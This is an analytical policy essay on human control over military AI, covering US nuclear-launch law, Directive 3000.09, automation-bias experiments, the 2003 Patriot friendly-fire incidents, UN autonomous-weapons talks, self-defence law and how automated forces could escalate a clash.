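A defender of automatic responses can argue that a rule set in advance may be more deliberate than an order given in panic. Officials can spend months on a rule, ask lawyers and sceptics to attack it, and test it in simulations. A president woken at night with ten minutes to decide can do none of this. Heller (2023) argues similarly that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well.

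The USS Vincennes is a good example for those who favour delegating the decision to machines in advance. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's own data showed it climbing. A computer that could fire only on a descending aircraft might have saved the passengers.

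In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a first strike would involve far more than five. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A designer could have written Petrov's reasoning into a rule, but only by foreseeing a false alarm that looked like a small attack.

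In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. A person gave the order, but the software had identified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. Whoever wrote those criteria did so long before the battle, with ample time to think, but still failed to exclude a friendly aircraft returning to base.

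Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, discusses a hypothetical in which Estonian and Russian patrols, each with an armed robot, meet on the border in the snow. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, and the Russian robot records the shots. A rule to return fire when fired upon sounds moderate and would probably pass any legal review, but here it would make the robot respond to an accident as if it were an attack.

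Rules set calmly in advance work best when a few physical measurements decide the matter, as with an object heading for a ship at twice the speed of an airliner. They work badly when an event's meaning depends on politics or someone's intent. They are also hard to test where the stakes are highest, since nobody has data on real nuclear attacks.

Much depends on what the system must do in cases the rule does not cover. It could be required to hold fire and alert a person. A ship with seconds to respond might then be hit, but a state whose submarines would survive an attack can choose to wait. An automatic defence of the ship is therefore easier to justify than an automatic nuclear launch.

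Deeks adds that adversaries may be less willing to forgive a machine's error than a human's, so a state should hesitate to use a system that is no more accurate than people. The argument for setting rules in calm periods also assumes that the people who set them deliberated. A secret delegation that a few officials drafted may have had less scrutiny than an order given after an hour's argument in a crisis.

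### What US law requires for nuclear weapons

Governments have shown little interest in letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, even though automatic retaliation might strengthen deterrence. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, and again in 2024, the US Defense Department promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France jointly pledged in 2022 to maintain human control. Later governments can change these policies.

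Congress put a narrower principle into the defence act for 2025, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons, but attaches no penalty or reporting duty to that policy. The policy covers the steps after the president's decision but not the "informing" that the Pentagon's promise includes, so it would not stop a president from relying on a machine's recommendation. It also does not forbid a president to delegate the decision to officers, as Eisenhower did.

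The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill is stricter. According to Arms Control Today, it would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which Markey, Lieu and two other legislators had sought in 2023. Read narrowly, this would only stop a machine from giving the order, though a broader reading might also rule out machine advice to the president about launching. The draft omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in June 2026. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress on 22 October to include strong limits in the bill.

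### What the United States and China have agreed

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary made the same point. The statement did not define control or provide for any checks, but both governments put the principle in writing, and it covers one decision that is fairly easy to identify.

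The understanding between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader but less certain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said neither country should start a "major military operation" without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement after the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

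TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do to be "involved". Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. Bessent also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which would seem to exclude a machine starting a war by itself. But a government could claim that a commander who switched on an automatic response a week before an attack was the human involved.

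## Human approval of individual strikes

Armed forces have a more settled idea of human involvement in a single strike than the one Bessent described. A commander approves the strike after staff have identified the target, estimated the harm to civilians and taken legal advice. All of these steps remain when armed forces use decision-support software, but the people carrying them out may no longer have time to notice a mistake.

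### What the commander approves

Staff first have to collect images, intercepted signals and reports until they are reasonably certain that they are looking at a lawful target, a standard that US forces call positive identification. They may also watch a site for hours or days to learn who comes and goes, which they call its pattern of life.

To estimate the harm to civilians, planners then work out how far the weapon's blast and fragments would reach, which buildings are within that distance and how many civilians are likely to be inside at the time of the strike. If the number is high, they can plan for a smaller bomb, a different angle of attack or a strike at night. When the estimate exceeds a limit that senior leaders set beforehand, the decision passes to a higher commander.

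A legal adviser applies three rules from the law of armed conflict. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means doing what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. The commander makes the decision after hearing the adviser, and the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information.

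Proportionality is the hardest of these rules to apply quickly because it requires comparing unlike things. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the value of destroying the radio mast on its roof depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that week.

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike. Analysts from an allied force have spent sixteen hours building up the target's pattern of life, and the ally's AI gives the target a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has not met any of the analysts, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to speak. The commander cannot repeat sixteen hours of work in 90 seconds and can only judge whether to trust that work.

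The article suggests that the operator read out the score, the model and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to agree to riskier strikes. The lawyer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not depend on the AI, and what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. These questions are sensible, but they would use up much of the 90 seconds, and often only the analysts who supplied the target could answer them.

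### An invented example with ten approvers

Suppose a headquarters has ten officers authorised to approve strikes. Each works a 12-hour shift without a break, and one officer decides on each target. Together they have 7,200 minutes a day, which allows an average of 7.2 minutes per target if there are 1,000 targets a day and about 43 seconds if there are 10,000.

In 7.2 minutes an officer could check the date of the latest image, look up the site on the no-strike list, read the estimate of civilian harm and ask the lawyer a question or two. These checks could catch an out-of-date image or a hospital next door. The officer would not have time to order a new image or track down the analyst behind a doubtful report, and so would have to set aside any target they seriously doubted.

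In 43 seconds an officer could read a summary and a confidence score, glance at the picture and see that the software had found no match on the no-strike list. All of this information would come from the system that proposed the target. The officer could refuse a target that looked absurd, but would have no independent evidence against a plausible but mistaken one.

Officers can also divide their time unevenly. If 900 of the 1,000 targets were clear-cut and took two minutes each, the other 100 could have 54 minutes each. Even with 10,000 targets, spending 20 seconds on each of 9,000 clear cases would leave about four minutes for each of the rest. But somebody has to sort the targets first, and a wrong target mistakenly sorted as clear-cut gets the least attention. A school on land that once belonged to a naval base, as at Minab in Iran, could easily pass for a clear-cut military site.

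At the average rate of the air war on Iran, about 340 targets a day, the ten officers would have 21 minutes for each target. A headquarters with enough people can keep up that pace without hurrying. The Israeli army's use of Lavender in Gaza is harder to judge, because the army rejects the reported figures, including approval times of about 20 seconds, as "baseless in fact". It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

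### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Directive 3000.09 also requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kathleen Hicks signed the current version in January 2023, the first major update since 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

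The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. According to Lawfare, it only sets out which weapons need extra review and bans no type of weapon, contrary to a common belief inside and outside the department. The 2023 version is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flowchart for officials and a working group to help them, but it imposes no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

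A vague standard has some advantages, because defending a ship against missiles calls for a different amount of judgement than a strike in a city, and one fixed rule would suit neither. But it is hard to say what would breach such a standard. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by an analyst at the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that an operator who merely scanned a recommendation before authorising it could satisfy the directive.

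Allies have chosen similar wording. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states argued for the stronger-sounding "meaningful human control". The Cove notes that the same law of armed conflict applies whichever phrase a country prefers, but that the phrases imply different procedures, training and records. Australia had not published its own standard for AI-derived targets, so in practice its officers used whatever standard an ally had built into the software.

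### Whether the rules changed in 2026

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It asked for a version that would "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, worried that a hurried revision would shorten testing and leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026).

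The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. Military Times, reporting on a congressional hearing in September, still described the 2023 version as the rule in force.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision to US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine calls current practice "human in the loop", foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The revision shows that the Pentagon no longer treats approval of each strike as a permanent requirement, but much of this language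 concerns the future, so it does not show that anyone has stopped approving strikes.

CSIS wants the definitions changed so that the directive treats the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. Decision-support software, which now mostly falls outside the directive's reviews, might then have to go through them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias long before armed forces used machine learning. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, 80 students worked on a simulated flight task, some with a computer that pointed out problems and was usually right. Students with the computer noticed 59 percent of the problems it missed, while those without it noticed 97 percent of the same problems. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, although their other instruments contradicted it.

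Michael Horowitz, who had led the Pentagon office behind the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too readily. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

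If that pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting errors. The experiment cannot confirm this, since it compared people who already differed in knowledge and trained no one. Its participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested the decision to strike more directly. In two experiments, 558 participants saw eight pictures for less than a second each, with a mark showing whether each was an enemy. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it was an enemy and whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then gave an opinion, which was in fact random. The researchers had warned participants that its advice could be wrong, but when the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in 58 percent of cases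 in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

This is a large effect, but the experiment's design made it likely. Participants had barely seen the pictures, so they had good reason to listen to another opinion. A real targeting system should also do better than chance, so deferring to it could raise accuracy on average. Deference is dangerous when the system is wrong, because the person is there to catch those errors.

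Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey tested the effect of time pressure by asking people to find dangerous objects in X-ray images of luggage. In one of their experiments, cutting the time per image from 9 seconds to 4.5 made people less accurate whether or not software advised them, so the advice did not make up for the lost time. None of these experiments varied how long trained officers had to review realistic target files. An experiment that did would be the most relevant to the invented headquarters, and an armed force could run it cheaply in an exercise.

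### The Patriot errors of 2003

Trained soldiers can defer to automated systems as readily as students do. The British inquiry into the Tornado shot down in March 2003 found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It concluded that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have stopped treating the jet as a missile once its flight path changed.

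Ten days later a Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had reported a ballistic missile. By the usual account, the crew's commander ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Unlike in the Tornado case, where a person approved a wrong recommendation, nobody realised that the order to ready the launchers amounted to approval to fire.

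Americans for Responsible Innovation says the crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, far less than the inquiry's figure for the decision. The difference affects the remedy, because a crew with only a few seconds needed more time, while a crew with a minute also needed training that gave them a reason to use it.

### A minimum time to decide

The argument for a minimum decision time rests on a three-level model of situational awareness, usually credited to the engineer Mica Endsley. An operator first perceives what is there, such as an object descending at a certain speed. The operator then comprehends what the facts mean together, for example that the object is on the route friendly jets take back to base. Finally, the operator projects what will happen next, in this case that the object will turn towards the runway. Each level depends on the one before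 it and takes time to reach, so an operator with very few seconds may never get past perception.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. It bases the figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars, which suggest that people need at least about three seconds to build minimal awareness and gain little after about seven. It also cites combat research in which soldiers identified targets much less well when position data was about ten seconds late. The rule would exempt defences against incoming rockets and shells, and commanders could waive it.

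The evidence for the five-second figure is weak. A driver looking up at a road only has to recognise a familiar scene, which is much easier than working out whether a building is still a barracks. The combat research was about data that arrived late, so it is a poor guide to the disadvantages of waiting.

The rule would also do little to limit the pace of strikes. The ten officers in the invented example could approve 86,400 targets a day without breaking it. If one officer received ten recommendations at once, all ten attacks could go ahead after the same five seconds, leaving half a second of attention for each. A limit on how many decisions one person makes in an hour would address this better.

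Critics object that any minimum delay before a strike gives the enemy an advantage, and Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that this could happen if China or Russia fields weapons that fire at machine speed. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in five seconds. If two drones detect each other at the same moment, the one that has to wait will probably lose. The group replies that US forces already operate with data delays, and that commanders could use the waiver. But commanders would probably use it most when they were under the greatest pressure, which is when they are most likely to trust a machine too readily.

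The objection is much weaker for buildings and other fixed targets. Waiting five seconds for each of 340 targets a day would take 28 minutes in total, even if none of the waits overlapped. A commander could wait several minutes before most such strikes, and five seconds would be far too short to check them. A single minimum is therefore likely to be too long for a duel between drones and too short for an attack on a building. Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow longer minimums where many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous, but would let commanders and the armed services set them.

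### Whether an approval proves control

The Pentagon says that people make every decision to strike. After Bloomberg reported the new doctrine, an official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The department told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, an operator "has always been in the loop" and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command.

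This misdescribes the directive, which also provides for autonomous weapons. It may still be accurate for decision-support systems such as Maven.

At a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, witnesses questioned the value of such approvals. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She argued that the person who presses it often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation, and said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that faster kill chains make it hard to establish whether anyone really thought about a strike before it happened.

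The commission opened the hearing with a case from 2004. Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers not to fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The case is a good example of what human judgement can add, but Ellison was standing in the street and could see the man's face. An officer looking at a drone image could not have seen it, with or without AI, and might well have approved a strike.

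Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought policymakers should worry less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that AI can also help verify intelligence. He said that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the software works within a limit that people set. In that case, giving the approver more time would change little.

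An approver also depends on how well the developers built and tested the software. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Most had taken at least some steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts.

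### Control exercised beforehand

Another response is to make the careful judgements before the fighting rather than during it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders set down what an autonomous system may do in conditions where they could not follow its actions in real time. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive that tells doctors what to do if they can no longer decide for themselves.

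She wants the people who will hold authority to get to know the system first, through its development, exercises and trials. Simulations would slow down a fast system, such as an automated cyber defence, so that commanders could work through each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks. Designers could run a drone swarm through many simulated battles and show commanders how widely the results varied. The commanders would then consult experts and write explicit terms stating which actions they were willing to permit. After an incident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the terms allowed.

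The proposal resembles pre-delegation and rules of engagement, but it also requires whoever signs to have experience with the particular system. This might have helped the Patriot crews in 2003, because a crew that had watched the system misclassify jets in a slowed-down simulation would have had a reason to doubt it.

As with any pre-delegated rule, the software still has to determine whether a particular lorry fits the terms. Machine-learning systems are least reliable when conditions differ from their training data. The longer paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not do well on images of Russia or Germany. Commanders would have to foresee such differences to write terms for them. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough, and accepts that the terms may not explain everything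 a system does.

The medical comparison is also imperfect because a patient consents to their own treatment, while a commander's directive decides what happens to other people. A doctor who reads the patient's directive can notice that it does not fit the case, but there may be no one to notice this about the commander's directive when the system acts.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress put forward several bills on military AI in 2026, including the HALO Act, the AI Guardrails Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. The rules that went furthest are in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Today traces most of their wording to a bill by senior Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the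 text in June.

The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds testable requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it fails. The system must give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Those records would help to address Klasing's doubt about whether an approval involved any thought. The requirements set no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many targets one operator may handle.

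The draft would write the directive's review process into law and require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The administration, however, had asked to cut the office's budget by two thirds. The committee also endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

Other Democratic proposals contained more specific protections against domestic surveillance. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the steps Congress was taking left important gaps in civilian protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a check before the Pentagon awards a contract that would require makers to document how a system is known to fail. It argues that an operator can do little about a design flaw once the system is in service.

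As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final defence bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled together with defence spending, and linked it to the dispute over funding the Iran war. If the bill fails, its supporters will be better placed in January. Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

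### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

In early September 2026, diplomats met in Geneva to work on a draft text. On the last day, over about 15 hours, the US and Russian delegations secured the removal of several provisions, according to three people familiar with the closed sessions. Their accounts appear in Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report. One of the removed provisions required AI systems to act predictably and reliably, and another required a person to verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

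The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The UN secretary-general had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and asked states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

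Some observers and former military officials suggest in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that states that want binding rules could leave the consensus process. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way would probably also lack the countries that build most of those weapons.

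Even a binding treaty might not cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve, since the talks are about weapons that attack without human approval. The deleted duty to verify targets would have covered such software. The expert group could restore that duty if all 128 parties agreed.

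## Self-defence law and diplomacy in a fast crisis

The Geneva talks are about how states may fight. Another part of international law governs when they may start, and its best-known test for striking before an attack arrives comes from a dispute over the American steamer *Caroline*. In December 1837 the ship was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada, who were holding an island in the Niagara River. A British party rowed to the New York shore at night, seized the ship, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. An American died in the raid.

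### "No moment for deliberation"

Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that it would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. In 1842 Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the test and argued that the raid had met it. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal applied Webster's words when it rejected Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. Lawyers call this condition imminence, meaning that the attack must be about to happen.

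Webster wanted the right to use force in self-defence to be narrow. A government that had time to protest, ask its neighbour to arrest the rebels or strengthen its own defences had to try those things first. But the faster an attack happens, the more easily a government can say it had no time to try them.

Suppose an enemy crew needs 20 minutes to prepare and fire a missile in view of satellites, and the defender needs 30 minutes to find and hit the launcher. To stop the missile, the defender has to decide ten minutes before the preparations begin, when there is nothing to see. If software cut the defender's 30 minutes to five, its leaders could wait until the crew had been at work for 15 minutes. But if the enemy then cut its own preparation to two minutes, the defender would again have to decide before seeing anything. The permission to strike first widens when an attack takes less time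 than the response to it.

Many governments already interpret imminence this way, for reasons other than AI, asking whether a state has reached its last good chance to prevent an attack, however far off the attack may be. The US national security strategy of 2002 called for adapting the concept to terrorists and rogue states. A 2011 Justice Department paper on killing US citizens who were al-Qaeda leaders held that an imminent threat did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. In 2026 the State Department's legal adviser could avoid the question of imminence by treating the bombing of Iran as part of an existing conflict.

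Webster's other condition, "no choice of means", could work against a government with good automated defences. If its ships can shoot down incoming drones automatically, it can protect them without bombing the base the drones came from. A state might also weaken its case by connecting warning software directly to weapons that strike the other side's territory, since it would then be partly responsible for having no moment for deliberation. No international court has ruled on either argument.

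### Article 51 and the speed of the Security Council

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against one another, with an exception in Article 51 for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments take those words literally and reject any earlier strike. Others, including the United States and Britain, say that the older right to forestall an imminent attack survived the Charter. Under either reading, the right lasts only until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately.

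The drafters of the UN Charter assumed that a war would last long enough for the Security Council to meet and act. To help it act quickly, they required each member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. The Council has often acted quickly. It condemned North Korea's invasion of the South on the day it happened in 1950, and did the same when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It took almost four months longer to authorise force to drive Iraq out, but governments spent that time on sanctions and negotiation.

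Vetoes have been a bigger obstacle to Security Council action than lack of time. In February 2022 the Council voted on a resolution on the second day of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. When a permanent member is fighting, the Council may never take the collective action that is supposed to replace self-defence, whether the war is fast or slow.

Even a united Security Council might be unable to stop an exchange between automated forces, because the exchange could be over before the ambassadors met. They could then only try to stop what followed. States could still be expected to report their use of force to the Council, since a diplomat can draft a letter in an hour, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a missing report may suggest a state did not believe its own claim of self-defence. But a government whose software fired first, or fired back at a target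 it had misidentified, might not know for days what to report.

### Whether a machine's warning can establish imminence

States have acted on warnings from machines since the invention of radar, and they don't discount a radar track of an incoming missile because a machine produced it. Predictions are more doubtful. Software that analyses satellite images, intercepted signals and troop movements might estimate that an attack is likely tomorrow, but the value of that estimate depends heavily on how likely an attack was to begin with.

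A hypothetical system detects 95 percent of real preparations for an attack. The table gives the chance that one of its warnings is correct in different circumstances.

| Situation | Chance that preparations are under way, before the warning | How often the system gives a false alarm | Chance that the warning is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1 in 10,000 | 1 percent | About 1 percent |
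| Crisis | 1 in 20 | 1 percent | About 83 percent |
| Crisis in which defensive moves resemble an attack | 1 in 20 | 10 percent | About 33 percent |

The same software's warning is nearly worthless in one case and strong in another. The figure in the second column is a political judgement about the adversary, and there have been too few wars between modern states for a machine to learn it reliably. The third row is probably the most realistic picture of a crisis, because a government that fears attack disperses its aircraft and puts its air defences on alert, just as it would before attacking.

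Courts have required strong evidence even for attacks that had already happened. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the US claim that it had acted in self-defence when it destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987, partly because the US had not proved that Iran fired the missile that hit a US-flagged tanker. A confidence score from a model whose workings the government would want to keep secret would be weaker evidence than the US offered in that case. Leaders could reasonably respond to such a score by raising the alert, sending a message or looking for confirmation from another source, but it could hardly justify a strike by itself.

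Acting on a prediction of aggression can also provoke it. Writing for the United Nations University, Marwala describes how a system that estimates a 70 percent likelihood of aggression might place its own side's forces in a defensive posture. The adversary's system detects the change, treats it as a sign of imminent attack and responds, which appears to confirm the original estimate. Marwala offers no real case, and people have long done this to each other without computers. With software, however, the estimates could update many times an hour, each based partly on the other side's reaction to the last.

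### What messages did in October 1962

Governments usually get out of such a spiral by asking the adversary what it is doing. Messages between them let each side check whether an event is what it seems, explain its own moves and offer terms that the other can accept without humiliation. This can take a long time, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis.

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments settled the crisis on 28 October. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) puts his advisers' recorded deliberations at 43 hours of meetings. Many of them first favoured an air strike, and Kennedy said afterwards that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. He chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider. Khrushchev's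 letter of 26 October, which suggested a settlement, took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full.

The next day a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Local commanders had given the order without asking Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States would bomb any battery that shot down a U-2, but he put the raid off. That evening his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador with an offer. The United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would quietly withdraw its missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev agreed the next morning. If the planned retaliation had been automatic, bombs would have fallen on Soviet troops before Robert Kennedy made the offer.

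Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and had it working by the end of August. They used teleprinters because written messages leave less room for mishearing and give leaders time to translate and consult. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked a US intelligence ship off Egypt, American aircraft headed for the area. Soviet officers could see the aircraft but could not tell their purpose, so President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that they were going to help the ship and not to join the war.

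A hotline helps only if the other side answers and the crisis lasts long enough for leaders to exchange messages. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Machine translation could remove most of the 12 hours that Khrushchev's letter took during the Cuban missile crisis, but a leader would still need time to decide whether to believe the message.

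### How two automated forces could escalate

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is accidental if a state never meant to commit the act, for instance because equipment failed, and inadvertent if the state meant the act but did not realise that it crossed a line the adversary cared about. In a hypothetical case, two rival states patrol a strait with uncrewed aircraft, and each has given its software rules that sound cautious.

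1. At the start, a navigation fault takes one of State A's drones into a zone that State B has closed.
2. After 10 seconds, B's system jams the drone's signals. B's officers chose jamming because it seemed milder than shooting.
3. After 15 seconds, A's software, which treats jamming as the opening of an attack, sends four armed drones towards the area and switches on their targeting radars.
4. After 40 seconds, B's system classes the radars as a sign of imminent fire and shoots the drones down from a battery on its coast.
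5. After a minute, A's system returns fire at the battery, and two minutes later a missile kills its crew.
6. After ten minutes, duty officers on both sides have a short report that the other side attacked. Ministers hear some time later.

The navigation fault is accidental escalation, and the jamming is inadvertent escalation. Each system would have followed its rules, and each government would have data suggesting that the other struck first, so both might invoke self-defence in good faith. The hotline would be open throughout, but neither side would yet know there was a reason to use it.

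Whether a clash escalates depends on how strong each reply is relative to the last. Suppose each side answers every hostile act with one *r* times as strong. If *r* is 0.8, the tenth reply has about a tenth of the original force and the clash dies out. If *r* is 1.2, the thirteenth reply is more than ten times as strong as the original act. Reaching that point takes about a minute with a reply every five seconds, but 13 hours if officers take an hour over each reply. The speed of the replies therefore determines whether anyone can step in and lower *r*, as Kennedy did when he put off the raid.

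The invented case depends most on the fifth step, in which software fires at a crewed position on another state's territory without human approval. Today's naval defences do not do this, and no one has documented a clash between two autonomous forces that continued in this way. Horowitz and colleagues point out that military accidents between states have often raised tensions but had not, when they wrote, led to escalation. That may be because people were there to interpret the accidents, or because governments were lucky.

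### The comparison with the 2010 flash crash

Writers who fear a "flash war" have in mind the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded about 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. The extra volume made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index dropped about 600 points in five minutes and recovered most of that within half an hour.

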